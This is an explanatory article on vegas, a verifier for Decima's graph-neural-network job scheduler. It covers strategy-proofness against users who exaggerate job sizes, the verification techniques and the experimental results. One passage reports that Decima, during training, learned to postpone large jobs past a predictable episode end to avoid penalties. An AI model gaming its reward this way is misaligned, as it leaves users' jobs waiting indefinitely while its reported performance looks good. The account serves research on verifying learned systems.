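# Gagandeep Singh and colleagues on verifying neural-network job schedulers

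## What is a learned job scheduler, and what does it mean to verify one?

A job scheduler is a program that decides which piece of work a cluster (a shared group of computers) runs next. Most schedulers follow rules that an engineer wrote, such as first come, first served. A learned scheduler makes its choices with a neural network, which its designers trained on many simulated workloads. In computer science, verifying a program means proving mathematically that it behaves as required on every input in some set, or finding an input on which it does not.

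In *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022) built vegas, a tool that proves or disproves properties of schedulers that use graph neural networks (GNNs), and tested it on Decima, the best known of these schedulers. Haoze Wu of Stanford University did the work as an intern at VMware Research, where co-author Nina Narodytska worked. Clark Barrett was also at Stanford, and Mahmood Sharif was at Tel Aviv University. The fifth author, Gagandeep Singh, was at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and VMware Research listed Singh as an affiliated researcher.

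Singh had a background in verification before this project. *Breakthroughs in Automated Formal Reasoning Lead to Gagandeep Singh's Prestigious Dissertation Award* (Seidlitz, 2021) describes Singh's doctorate at ETH Zurich on the automated analysis of programs and neural networks, which also produced a public tool called ERAN. In the same period, Singh and three co-authors published DeepPoly (2019), a method for bounding the values a neural network can produce. DeepPoly is a component of vegas. Singh's personal web page still lists neural networks for computer systems "with formal guarantees" among the group's topics.

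### Jobs, stages and the frontier

Suppose a company wants yesterday's sales broken down by region. Spark, the open-source data-processing system that Decima's designers worked with, would turn this request into a job made of stages. One stage might read the sales records, another the list of shops, and the last might join the two. Each stage performs a single operation on many slices of data, and the work on one slice is called a task. Worker processes called executors run the tasks.

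The join cannot start until both reading stages have finished, because it needs their output. Draw each stage as a node, with an arrow to every stage that needs its output, and the result is the job graph. A frontier node is a stage whose prerequisites have all finished, so that it can run now. At the start of the sales job both reading stages are frontier nodes and the join is not. (Wu and colleagues define a frontier node as one with "no children". This looks like a slip: given the direction of their own arrows, the stage without children is the join.)

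When executors come free, the scheduler has to choose among the frontier nodes of every job in the cluster, and the order in which it runs them affects how long jobs take. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018), which introduced Decima, gives the example of a job with two branches that meet in a final join. One branch holds 90 task-seconds of work and the other holds 10. A schedule that finishes both branches together completes the job in about 20 units of time. Starting with the bigger branch, which may seem sensible, takes about 28 because the join has to wait for the small branch.

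A scheduler must also decide how many executors to give each job. In tests by Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019), one standard database query on 100 GB of data kept speeding up until it had 40 parallel tasks, while another gained little beyond 20. Finding the best schedule for arbitrary collections of such jobs is computationally intractable, so working systems use simple rules. The choice of rule has a large effect on completion time. In a demonstration from the slides for their conference talk, jobs took an average of 225 seconds under first come, first served, 135 when the shortest job went first, and 120 when jobs shared the executors fairly, compared with 98 under Decima.

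### How Decima scores a stage

Decima runs whenever the set of available stages changes, for instance because a stage has finished or a new job has arrived. Its input is the job graphs plus five numbers for each stage:

- how many executors the stage's job has
- whether the executors now on offer come from that job
- how many executors are on offer
- the total work left in the stage (tasks left times task duration)
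- the number of tasks left

This list appears in Wu and colleagues' paper and in *actor_agent.py* in Decima's released code. The original Decima paper has a slightly different five. It uses average task duration instead of total work, and it counts the executors on the stage instead of those on the whole job. The last two numbers in the code's list matter most for what follows, because Wu and colleagues let a dishonest user inflate them.

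A stage's own numbers are a poor guide to its importance, since a quick stage may be holding up an enormous one. Decima therefore uses a GNN, a neural network that computes a vector for each node from the node's own features and those of the nodes connected to it. The vector is the node's embedding. The rule for computing it, known as message passing, is

$$e_i = g\Big[\sum_j f(e_j)\Big] + x_i$$

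where $x_i$ holds the features of stage $i$, the sum runs over the stages that directly need stage $i$'s output, and $f$ and $g$ are small neural networks. The computation begins at the end of the job and works backwards, against the arrows.

Suppose a job has two stages with one feature each, $f(e) = 2e$, and $g$ leaves its input unchanged. The final stage has feature 1. Nothing depends on it, so the sum is empty and its embedding is $0 + 1 = 1$. The runnable stage before it has feature 3, so its embedding is $2 \times 1 + 3 = 5$, where the 3 comes from the stage itself and the 2 from the stage that depends on it. In a longer job the same step repeats, so the embedding of a frontier node includes information about everything downstream of it.

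Many GNNs omit $g$, but Mao and colleagues found that they needed it, because a good scheduler should be able to compute a stage's critical path, the longest chain of work that starts there. That calculation takes a maximum over the following stages, which a plain sum of transformed embeddings cannot express. Applying $g$ to the sum makes this possible, at least approximately. For example, $f(e) = \exp(ne)$ and $g(s) = \log(s)/n$ approximate a maximum when $n$ is large. With $n = 3$ and two following stages whose embeddings are 2 and 5, the result is 5.00004. (Mao and colleagues print the logarithm and the exponential swapped, which does not give a maximum.) Decima is not programmed with these particular functions, but training could find similar ones.

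Applying the same rule again produces one summary vector for each job and one for the whole cluster. A final small network takes a stage's embedding and the two summaries and returns the stage's score as a single number. Because every stage passes through the same few networks, Decima can handle any number of jobs of any shape with only 12,736 parameters. A decision takes less than 15 milliseconds on average. Decima also limits how many executors the chosen job may use, but Wu and colleagues' formal model covers only the choice of stage.

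In that model, the frontier node with the highest score always runs next. The released code instead converts the scores into probabilities and draws a stage at random. It does this even after training, because the test script, *test.py*, calls the same routine. With two candidates scoring 2 and 1, the model always picks the first, while the code picks it about 73% of the time. This difference affects how to read any proof about Decima. If a stage provably never has the top score, the code can still choose it, with a probability below one half at each decision.

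### What the training rewards

Mao and colleagues trained Decima by reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, rather than on examples of correct schedules. The network schedules a simulated workload and receives a reward after each action. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters so that actions with better-than-average results become more likely. The reward is a penalty equal to the time since the previous action multiplied by the number of unfinished jobs, so ten seconds with four jobs in the system gives a penalty of 40. Reducing the total penalty reduces the average job completion time.

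A burst of large jobs can make a good decision look bad, so Mao and colleagues replayed each sequence of arrivals several times and judged whether a decision was better than average only against other runs of the same sequence. They also began training with short runs, because an untrained scheduler soon builds up a large backlog and learns little once it has one.

If a run ended at a predictable moment, the network could learn to put off large jobs until after the end, where they incurred no penalty. In continuous use, some of those jobs would wait indefinitely. Mao and colleagues observed this behaviour and removed the incentive by ending the runs at random times.

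That flaw showed up in the quantity the designers were measuring, but other flaws might not. The reward counts seconds and unfinished jobs, and it doesn't measure whether users describe their jobs honestly. With first come, first served, anyone can see that exaggerating a job's size will not move it up the queue, because the rule ignores size. Decima uses size, but through thousands of learned parameters, and reading them would not show whether exaggerating helps.

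Wu and colleagues checked a Decima network that they had trained themselves with the published code and its default settings. They stopped training after 10,000 runs, when the average completion time had levelled off, and report that their network performed similarly to the original.

### Specifications, proofs and counterexamples

Verifying a scheduler requires a specification of what should be true. The specification consists of a precondition, which picks out a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which must hold for every input in that set. In vegas, the precondition fixes the job graphs and lets chosen features vary within limits. The postcondition can constrain the scores at a single decision or rule out certain sequences of scheduling decisions, called traces.

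To illustrate with the two-stage job above, suppose that a stage's score is its embedding and that a competing job has a frontier node with a score of 9.5. The owner of the two-stage job can declare any value $x$ for the feature of the runnable stage, whose score is then $x + 2$. The precondition is that $x$ lies between 3 and 7, and the postcondition is that the competing job goes first. Since $x + 2$ is at most 9, which is less than 9.5, the specification holds for all of the infinitely many values of $x$ in that range.

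If the upper limit is raised to 7.6, the specification is false, because any value above 7.5 pushes the score past 9.5. The input $x = 7.6$ is then a counterexample, an input that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition. Testing could easily miss the problem, since the bad values fill about 2% of the range and twenty tests at random points would all pass roughly 64% of the time. A tester could find it here by trying the largest value. But Decima's scores need not rise steadily with any feature, so the worst case may be anywhere in the range, and several features vary at once. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that standard practice checks a network on finitely many inputs, and that the untested inputs can be hugely numerous and can include ones that are common in real use.

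A verifier can prove the specification, disprove it with a counterexample, or report that the answer is unknown. An unknown result can mean that time ran out, or it can come from the approximations that make verification practical. Many verifiers compute a region that is certain to contain every possible output but may be larger than necessary. In the first version of the toy case, where the true scores run from 5 to 9, a crude method might establish only that they lie between 5 and 11. Since 11 is more than 9.5, that bound does not prove the specification, and the verifier cannot find a counterexample because the specification is true.

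A verifier is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved, which is what makes its proofs valuable. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query. That is much harder. Singh and colleagues point out that no method can decide every question about every program, and that even standard robustness questions about simple networks are NP-complete, which in practice means that the running time can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Wu and colleagues prove that their basic procedure is sound. For a network like Decima, whose neurons each compute a function made of two straight lines, it is also complete when it can fall back on an exact solver. With a time limit, some queries still come back unknown.

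How much a proof covers also depends on its precondition. Wu and colleagues tested local properties, each of which starts from one concrete state of the cluster, with particular jobs at particular points of progress, and varies some of its features. A proof then covers every permitted value of those features, but does not apply to a cluster with one more job in the queue. A global property would cover all starting states of a given kind. Wu and colleagues note that vegas could in principle prove one for every collection of jobs below a given size by checking the possible job graphs one at a time, but they left this for future work.

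## What was Decima asked to guarantee, and did it?

Wu and colleagues mainly checked whether Decima is strategy-proof, which means that a user gains nothing by misreporting what a job needs. First come, first served has this property, and so does constrained max-min fairness, a rule that shares machines as evenly as possible when some jobs can run only on certain machines. To check Decima, they had to state the property in a form that vegas could handle, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of "gains nothing".

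### Exaggeration at a single decision

Take one concrete state of the cluster, in which Decima would next run a stage from some job. Pick a different job and suppose that its owner is dishonest. For each frontier node $i$ of that job, let $d_i$ be the true total duration of the remaining tasks and $t_i$ the true number of them, and let $d_i'$ and $t_i'$ be the values the owner reports. The precondition is that, for every such node,

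$$d_i \le d_i' \le \alpha d_i, \qquad t_i \le t_i' \le \alpha t_i, \qquad \frac{d_i'}{t_i'} \ge \frac{d_i}{t_i}$$

where $\alpha$ is a number greater than 1. The owner may multiply both figures by up to $\alpha$ but may not make the average task look shorter than it is. Everything else about the cluster stays the same, although the printed formula leaves this implicit.

Write $p_i'$ for the score that Decima gives stage $i$ after the lie. The postcondition is that no frontier node $i$ of the dishonest job satisfies

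$$p_i' > p_j' \quad \text{for every frontier node } j \text{ of the other jobs.}$$

In other words, the dishonest job still does not run next. A tie counts as a pass.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 20, the value used in the single-step tests, and the dishonest job has one frontier node with 10 tasks totalling 100 seconds. The owner may report between 10 and 200 tasks and between 100 and 2,000 seconds, as long as the average is at least 10 seconds per task. A report of 50 tasks and 600 seconds is allowed, since the average is 12. A report of 200 tasks and 1,000 seconds breaks the rules because the average is only 5, even though each figure is within its own limit. A proof has to cover every permitted report. On a chart of tasks against seconds, these reports fill a triangle that covers half of the rectangle allowed by the first two limits.

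Neural-network verification usually tests for adversarial robustness, which requires that a slight change to the input leave the network's decision unchanged. For example, a photograph of a cat should still be labelled "cat" after a few pixels are altered. Strategy-proofness allows far larger changes to the input and restricts the output less. A user's exaggerated figures enter Decima's summary of the whole cluster, so they can shift the score of every waiting stage. As a result, Decima may run a third user's job instead of the one it would have chosen given honest reports. This does not violate strategy-proofness, because the liar's own job still has to wait.

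### Several decisions in a row

An exaggerated report could fail to get a job scheduled at the next decision but succeed at the one after that. Wu and colleagues therefore define a version of the property for $T$ decisions. It starts from a state where the job would not run within the next $T$ decisions if reports were honest. The precondition is the same as before, and the postcondition is that no trace of at most $T$ decisions includes any of the job's frontier nodes. With $T = 1$, this is the single-step property. They tested $T = 5$, with exaggerations of up to ten times.

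Wu and colleagues also examined whether Decima stays with one job for several decisions in a row. Moving an executor from one job to another wastes time because Spark has to start a new process, which takes two to three seconds according to Mao and colleagues. A scheduler is $K$-local if, whenever it turns to a job with at least $K$ stages left, it picks stages from that job for at least $K$ decisions in a row. Wu and colleagues checked 2-locality over five decisions in a cluster with one executor. With two jobs A and B, the sequence A, A, B, B passes, but A, B, A, B fails if A had two or more stages left at the start. They wanted to know whether Decima is fast because it stays with one job, and did not think every scheduler should be 2-local.

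### The verdicts

| Property | Largest exaggeration | Queries | Proved | Disproved | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy-proofness, one decision | 20 times | 298 | 257 | 20 | 28 |
| Strategy-proofness, five decisions | 10 times | 30 | 22 | 8 | 0 |
| 2-locality, five decisions | 10 times | 30 | 13 | 17 | 0 |

Decima is therefore not strategy-proof in general. In some states, a user can get a job run sooner by exaggerating its size, and vegas produced exaggerated sizes that have this effect. Wu and colleagues suggest that the training procedure may need adjusting.

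The numbers in the first row sum to 305, seven more than the 298 queries, in both the preprint and the published version. A table in the same paper lists 275 queries as solved within the one-hour limit (49 of the 66 with five jobs and 226 of the 232 with ten), which leaves 23 unsolved. Raising the limit to two hours settled four of those. The first row's 28 unknowns match the number left unsolved by a lighter configuration of vegas, which solved 270, so the row's three figures may come from different runs. If only one of them is wrong, vegas proved at least 250 queries and disproved at least 13. The tool's public repository, *vegas*, includes all 298 queries and a script for running them, so rerunning them could settle the count.

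Wu and colleagues conclude from the 17 failures of 2-locality that Decima must owe its performance to other factors. The evidence for this is weak, because a single bad input is enough to disprove the property, and they reused the precondition from the strategy-proofness tests, which allows jobs exaggerated up to ten times. Decima could switch jobs early for a few strange reports and still stay with one job nearly all the time in ordinary use.

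### The choice of test states

Wu and colleagues wanted hard problems for their verifier, so they looked for states where a lie had a good chance of working. For that reason, 20 out of 298 should not be read as an overall failure rate of 7%. They simulated workloads of five and ten jobs, using 25 random seeds, until Decima had scheduled a third of the stages. At each step they added up the scores of each job's frontier nodes and ranked the jobs by total. If the top two totals were less than 0.9 apart, they kept the state and made the second-ranked job the dishonest one.

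Decima's choice is easier to change when two jobs are nearly tied, so violations are probably rarer in everyday operation. The tests do not show how much rarer, because they include no states from the last two thirds of a run and no cases where the third- or fourth-placed job is misreported. The 298 queries also come from at most 50 simulated workloads, so many must be moments from the same run, with mostly the same jobs waiting.

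Because jobs are ranked by total score, a job with one excellent stage can rank below a job with three mediocre ones, even though Decima would run the excellent stage next. If Decima would already run the runner-up next, its owner has no need to lie, and the postcondition fails on honest figures. The definition excludes such states, but the published selection steps do not mention a check for them, and any that were included would have inflated the number of counterexamples.

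The five-decision queries went through more filtering. Wu and colleagues looked for states where the best stages of the top two jobs scored almost equally, and kept those where exaggeration left Decima with more than one possible next move. They also added the states two and four steps earlier, which gave them 55 starting points. The table includes only the 30 for which a less computationally demanding, approximate version of vegas listed traces that could not happen. Decima failed 8 of these 30, a higher share than in the single-step tests. But the two sets differ in the states, the size of the permitted lie and the number of decisions, so the comparison does not show that looking further ahead makes Decima easier to cheat.

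A proof for exaggerations of up to 20 times also covers every smaller exaggeration from the same state. A counterexample, however, might need an exaggeration of only 5% or one close to 20 times, and the published totals count either as one failure. An operator would care about the difference, since a twentyfold exaggeration is much easier to spot.

The model also differs from the released code, because it always runs the top-scoring stage, while the code draws a stage at random according to the scores. Suppose only two stages are waiting and their scores differ by 0.9. Without any lie, the code picks the lower-scoring stage about 29% of the time. A lie that raised this to 49% would benefit the liar considerably, but the property would still hold because the liar's stage never has the top score.

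### Lies outside the definition

The dishonest owner in these tests can change only two figures, and only for frontier nodes. A real user could also misdescribe later stages, which could change a frontier node's score because its embedding includes information about everything downstream. The tests also fix the shape of the job graph, so the owner can't split one large job into several small ones.

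The owner also starts exaggerating only in the middle of a run, after Decima has reached each test state using honest figures. An owner who had lied since submitting the job would have influenced the earlier decisions, and the cluster might never have reached that state.

A user who exaggerates might also gain executors without moving up the queue, which the property would not detect. Mao and colleagues designed Decima to compute a job's executor limit from the summaries of the job and the cluster, both of which include the exaggerated figures. Users ultimately care about when their jobs finish. *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance* (2014) had already criticised the economic theory of fair sharing for ignoring the arrival and completion of jobs, and argued that strategy-proofness needs rethinking to take them into account. The five-decision property has the same limitation, since it assumes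 that no new job arrives during the five decisions.

The most important omission is probably under-reporting. The precondition only lets the owner make a job look bigger, but Decima's training encourages it to favour jobs that look small. Suppose a 10-second job and a 100-second job are waiting for one executor. If the short one runs first, they finish at 10 and 110 seconds, an average of 60. If the long one runs first, they finish at 100 and 110 seconds, an average of 105. A scheduler trained to reduce the average should learn to prefer the first order, and Mao and colleagues attribute part of Decima's advantage to finishing short jobs quickly. In their demonstration with ten jobs, five were done within 40 seconds. The owner of the 100-second job could exploit this preference by declaring that it takes 5 seconds. It would then finish 10 seconds sooner, and the honest user's job would finish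 100 seconds later.

Decima does more than put short jobs first, and the counterexamples prove that overstating a job's figures sometimes helps the job. This might be because a bigger figure can be a sign that a stage is holding up a lot of work, or that a job can keep many executors busy.

Which lie is likelier also depends on where the figures come from. Mao and colleagues mention profiles of past runs and measurements taken while a job is running. A user can inflate measured figures by padding the job with useless work, but cannot make the job appear shorter than it is. Exaggeration is therefore the more practical lie in a cluster that measures its jobs, though the cluster must also run the padding. Under-reporting looks more tempting in a cluster that relies on what users declare, and none of the verdicts above cover it. Vegas could check it without a new method, because replacing the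 first two limits with $d_i/\alpha \le d_i' \le d_i$ and $t_i/\alpha \le t_i' \le t_i$, and dropping the third, gives a precondition of the kind it already accepts.

### From one starting state to many

The properties in the table are all local, and according to its documentation, *vegas* supports only properties of "a particular job profile". Wu and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that local properties are popular in neural-network verification, and that even a local proof is stronger than testing a finite number of inputs, as earlier researchers had done to evaluate complex scheduling policies.

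Singh and colleagues also wrote down a global version but did not check it. It keeps the job graphs fixed but lets the honest figures vary along with the reported ones. The precondition also requires a particular stage to have the top score when every job is honest, and the postcondition is again that the dishonest job does not run next. To fully cover one set of job graphs, they would have to repeat the check for every possible winning stage and every possible dishonest job.

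Wu and colleagues name two practical obstacles. First, the verifier has to follow Decima's scores for the honest and the reported figures at the same time, which takes two copies of the network and doubles the size of the problem. Second, the rule about average task duration stops being linear once the honest figures can vary. In the earlier example the honest average was 10 seconds, so the rule was $d' \ge 10t'$. With varying figures it becomes $d't \ge dt'$, which multiplies unknowns together, and vegas accepts only linear constraints. They suggest replacing the rule with a linear approximation that allows slightly more than the original. Any proof would still be valid, but the verifier might also find "counterexamples" that rely on lies the original rule forbids.

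Even then, each proof would apply to only one arrangement of job graphs. Jobs in the test states had about nine stages on average, and nine stages can be connected in more than three billion ways without creating a loop. Wu and colleagues expect that covering many arrangements would require new techniques for reasoning about graphs of different shapes together.

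## How does vegas reach a proof?

Even with the job graphs fixed, Decima is harder to verify than the image classifiers that most verification tools handle. To analyse one decision, vegas first writes out every step of message passing with its own copy of the small networks. For the test states this produces a network of 140 layers, counting each weighted sum and each activation function as a layer, whereas existing verifiers typically handle fewer than 20. The postcondition also covers every frontier node of the dishonest job, any of which might be chosen. In the five-decision property, the cluster changes after each decision. Wu and colleagues developed a separate technique for each of these problems and measured how much it helped.

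### Forward and backward passes

A typical neuron in Decima computes a weighted sum and then applies a function called Leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a small constant. If the constant is 0.1, then 3 stays 3 and −3 becomes −0.3. The function's graph is two straight lines that meet at zero. A verifier can treat the neuron exactly if the sign of the weighted sum is certain, but otherwise it has to allow for both lines.

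DeepPoly does this by enclosing the bent line between two straight ones. Suppose the input $x$ lies between −1 and 1. The upper bound is the line through the two end points, $0.55x + 0.45$. At $x = 0$ the true output is 0, but the bound allows values up to 0.45. This error carries into the next layer, which adds its own, and the total can grow exponentially with depth.

An exact solver avoids the slack by considering the two lines separately. With five jobs, the median test network has 5,845 of these neurons, so there are $2^{5845}$ ways to choose a line for each. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially.

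Vegas tries to tighten the bounds before it resorts to an exact solver. Ordinary forward analysis uses the postcondition only at the very end, when it compares the final bounds with the outputs that would break the property. Vegas also uses the postcondition to work backwards:

1. It pushes bounds forward from the precondition to the scores with DeepPoly. If none of the scores within those bounds breaks the postcondition, the property holds.
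2. Otherwise, it assumes that the output is bad and goes back through the layers. For each neuron it solves two linear programs, which find the smallest and largest values the neuron could have if the output were bad.
3. If some neuron has no possible value left, no permitted input leads to a bad output, so the property holds.
4. If every neuron still has possible values, vegas goes forward again with the tighter bounds, and repeats the cycle.
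5. When a round no longer settles which line applies for any further neuron, usually within six rounds, vegas passes the problem and its improved bounds to Gurobi, a commercial solver, for an exact answer.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the backward step with a small network that scores two stages. The property is that the second stage always scores higher. If $x_8$ and $x_9$ are the outputs of the last hidden layer, the two scores are

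$$x_{10} = -x_8 - x_9, \qquad x_{11} = x_8 + 2x_9 + 2.$$

The forward pass shows only that $x_{10}$ is at most 1 and $x_{11}$ is at least −2, so it cannot rule out a bad output, where $x_{10} \ge x_{11}$. Now assume that the output is bad. Since $x_{11}$ is no larger than $x_{10}$, it must also be at most 1. Therefore $x_8 + 2x_9 + 2 \le 1$, which rearranges to

$$x_9 \le \frac{-1 - x_8}{2}.$$

The forward bounds also show that $x_8$ is at least −0.45, so $x_9$ is at most $(-1 + 0.45)/2 = -0.275$. (The paper prints the bound on $x_8$ as −0.045, but only −0.45 gives the stated result of −0.275.) The lower bound on $x_9$ is −0.3. This whole range is negative, so only one of the two lines applies, and the next forward pass can treat this neuron exactly.

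In the paper, the backward pass continues to the first hidden layer and reaches a contradiction there. A lower bound of −0.45 on $x_8$ gives a shorter proof. The condition $x_{10} \ge x_{11}$ rearranges to $2x_8 + 3x_9 \le -2$, but the left-hand side is at least $2(-0.45) + 3(-0.3) = -1.8$, so a bad output is impossible.

The method is sound because the bounds on a neuron include every value it could take on a counterexample, meaning a permitted input that leads to a bad output. They may include other values too, since the linear programs also replace bent lines with straight-line approximations. But if no values are left within the bounds, there can be no counterexample. Wu and colleagues also prove that further rounds never loosen the bounds.

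In Decima's network, some values skip over many layers because message passing adds in each stage's own features separately. When vegas works backward through the network, it therefore processes a layer only after all the layers that use its output. This order depends on the job graphs, since each arrangement of jobs unrolls into a different network.

### What the backward pass gained

A backward pass takes a lot of computation because it solves two linear programs per neuron, or more than 11,000 for a typical five-job query, although vegas can process the neurons of a layer in parallel. To test whether backward passes were worthwhile, Wu and colleagues ran three versions on the 298 single-decision queries, each with the exact solver as a fallback. Every query had a one-hour limit, 32 processor threads and 128 GB of memory.

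| Analysis before the exact solver | Five-job queries solved (of 66) | Ten-job queries solved (of 232) | Average time per solved ten-job query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 26 | 207 | 221 seconds |
| Forward, backward, forward | 46 | 224 | 206 seconds |
| Repeated rounds | 49 | 226 | 324 seconds |

Most of the improvement comes from the first backward pass. Repeating the passes solved only five more queries and added about two minutes to the average ten-job query. Repetition helps mainly with the hardest problems, and it outperformed the single-round version only when the time limit exceeded about 1,000 seconds. Both versions are far too slow to run before each scheduling decision, so the checks have to be done in advance.

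The five-job queries were harder than the ten-job ones, even though their networks are about half the size. Wu and colleagues do not explain why. One possible reason is that a dishonest job must outscore every other job to run next. With nine other jobs instead of four, a bad output has to meet more conditions, which makes it easier to rule out.

Wu and colleagues say the forward-only version is equivalent to ERAN in its best configuration for exact verification. They ran no outside tools because, to their knowledge, none could handle a GNN without substantial extra programming. The comparison is therefore good evidence that backward passes improve on forward analysis alone, but it doesn't show how vegas would rank against the strongest verifiers of the time.

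In a second experiment, they removed the exact solver, so a query counted as solved only if the bounds alone proved the property. They lowered the largest exaggeration from 20 times to 8. They also tested two networks that recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image set. For these, the property was that changing each pixel by up to 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, would not change the network's answer.

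| Queries | Forward only | One backward pass | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decima, five jobs (66) | 0 | 22 | 25 |
| Decima, ten jobs (232) | 0 | 83 | 94 |
| Digits, five hidden layers (100) | 31 | 52 | 56 |
| Digits, eight hidden layers (100) | 24 | 43 | 46 |

The contrast between 0 and 119 Decima proofs depends on the choice of 8. Wu and colleagues chose this value because forward analysis alone can prove most of the properties when the limit is below 1.5, while at higher limits bounds alone usually fail, whichever version produces them. The digit results check the technique on a more ordinary problem. Repeated rounds proved 102 properties there, compared with 55 for forward analysis, so the technique is useful beyond schedulers.

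### One check for several stages

If the dishonest job has four frontier nodes, a violation could occur in four ways, because any of the four might get the top score. Vegas can often avoid running the whole analysis four times, because the same final network turns every stage's embedding into a score. Vegas replaces the four stages with one imaginary stage, whose embedding can be anything in a region that covers all of theirs. Wu and colleagues call this node abstraction.

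In their example, three stages have embeddings in the ranges [−2, 2], [−1, 3] and [3, 5]. The imaginary stage gets the range [−2, 5], which contains all three. If one check proves that no embedding in that range can beat the competing stage, it also proves that none of the three real stages can.

If the check fails, the property might still be true. A real stage's embedding depends on the same reported figures as the job and cluster summaries, but the imaginary stage's embedding can vary independently of the rest of the cluster. The verifier may therefore find a "counterexample" that combines an embedding with summaries that could never occur with it. When embeddings consist of several numbers, the joined region can also contain combinations of values that none of the real stages could have.

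After a failure, vegas removes one stage from the group and checks it separately. It picks the stage whose removal shrinks the region most. In the example, removing the first stage would leave [−1, 5], removing the second would leave [−2, 5], and removing the third would leave [−2, 3], so vegas removes the third. Suppose that a stage's score is its embedding and the competing stage scores 4. The first check fails because the region reaches 5. The second check succeeds for the two remaining stages, whose embeddings are at most 3, so only the third stage needs a separate check.

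Node abstraction mainly makes proofs faster, and adds few that vegas could not already find. Wu and colleagues tested it on the 92 queries in which the dishonest job had at least four frontier nodes. Vegas solved all 66 of the ten-job queries with or without it, but the total running time fell from 33,061 seconds to 16,028. Of the 26 five-job queries, it solved 19 with node abstraction and 18 without. In two cases the technique saved no time or slowed vegas down, because the group checks kept failing and vegas had to check most of the stages individually.

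### Following several decisions

For properties that cover several decisions, vegas builds the possible traces one decision at a time. It starts with an empty trace and finds which stages could run next under at least one permitted report. It creates a longer trace for each of these stages, then repeats the process for each new trace.

Suppose the property is that stage 5 never runs before stage 3. If a trace begins with stages 1, 4 and 3, vegas can abandon it, because stage 3 has run and nothing later can break the property. If vegas finds that the trace 4, 1, 2, 5 is possible, the property is false. If neither stage 3 nor stage 5 has run, vegas extends the trace. The search always ends, but the number of traces can grow quickly. Five choices at each of five decisions could produce 3,125 traces.

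The difficult part is making sure that a single lie accounts for the whole trace. For example, Decima might pick stage A first only if the owner reports a figure above 6, and then pick stage B only if the figure is below 5. Each choice is possible by itself, but no single figure leads to both. A verifier that considers only the current decision would wrongly include the sequence A, B. Wu and colleagues call this an incomplete encoding. Its proofs are sound because it includes every real trace, but it cannot establish that a violation is real, because the violation might occur only in an impossible trace.

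A complete encoding keeps the conditions from all the earlier decisions. The simplest way to build one is to add another copy of the whole network for each decision, but this soon makes the problem too large. Message passing in Decima stays within a job, so scheduling a stage from one job normally leaves the embeddings in the other jobs unchanged. Vegas can therefore reuse that part of the encoding, a technique Wu and colleagues call proof transfer.

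With five jobs and five decisions, the simple approach needs 25 message-passing encodings, one per job at each decision. Proof transfer needs five for the first decision and one for each of the next four, or nine in total. Vegas still has to update the cluster summary and the scores at every decision, because these depend on all the jobs.

The three approaches performed as follows on 55 starting states with a two-hour limit:

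| Encoding | Average time | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 350 seconds | 0 |
| Complete, full copies | 3,582 seconds | 15 |
| Complete, proof transfer | 1,129 seconds | 0 |

The average for full copies counts each timeout as 7,200 seconds, so it understates the true average time. Proof transfer was at least three times faster on average and finished every case.

It was also about three times slower than the incomplete encoding, which gave up precision for speed. The incomplete encoding listed impossible traces in 30 states, and in one of them it explored 203 traces when only two were possible. Across all 30, it proved strategy-proofness in 19 cases, compared with 22 for proof transfer, and 2-locality in 8 cases, compared with 13. It could not confirm any violations. These comparisons cover only the states where the incomplete encoding made mistakes, so its average disadvantage over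 all 55 states would be smaller.

### Later tools and theoretical limits

Forward-backward analysis has since become part of Marabou, a general-purpose verifier. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes it as one of seven ways the tool can tighten bounds. The default remains DeepPoly, which the tool groups with a similar method called CROWN. Haoze Wu and Barrett worked on both projects, so this was not independent adoption. The 2024 paper lists the Decima study among Marabou's applications.

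Marabou 2.0 can also produce a certificate when it finds that no counterexample exists. A separate program can then check the reasoning, which guards against a bug in the verifier. Certificates do not yet work with some of the tool's other features, including its parallel mode.

Vegas requires the connections between stages to stay fixed. In *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features*, Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2024) developed a method that allows both the features and some of the connections to vary over several steps of message passing. It describes the possible values with curved regions, defined by polynomials, that preserve the dependencies between those values. The running time grows only polynomially with the number of uncertain features and connections, but the method's approximations may leave a query unsettled.

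Exact answers are possible for small networks. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents GNNev, which checks whether a prediction can change when someone adds or deletes connections or alters a node's features. Like vegas, GNNev starts from the output. It first gives the solver only the last layer and bounds on the values that enter it. If this rules out a changed prediction, it stops. Otherwise, it adds the layer before. In one test on fraud data from Amazon, changing only the length of a username, within a range of 1 to 10, was enough to alter the prediction for 29.1% of nodes.

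GNNev could not simply replace vegas. Liu and colleagues tested it on GNNs with three message-passing layers, and the computation it needs grows quickly with the number of connections that may change. They also report that a newer tool, RobLight, is faster, though it handles only changes to connections. Still, this work is relevant to lies about a job's shape, which the tests of Decima left out.

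Covering every possible graph is much harder. In *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2026), Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues studied GNNs that store numbers with a limited number of bits and give each node a sum over the whole graph as well as over its neighbours. A typical question is whether everything such a network classifies as a dog is also an animal, whatever the graph looks like. They proved that such questions are coNEXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time needed grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem.

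This theorem does not apply directly to Decima, because vegas models Decima with real numbers and Decima computes its cluster summary only after message passing. The theorem also concerns graphs of unlimited size. When Chernobrovkin and colleagues capped the number of nodes, the problem became coNP-complete, which is still hard but much closer in difficulty to verifying an ordinary neural network. Even then, their prototype became much slower when the graph grew from one node to two. Vegas handled test states with about 90 stages, but it used specialised bounds and was given the connections between stages in advance.

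## Why verify machine learning in infrastructure, and does the case hold up?

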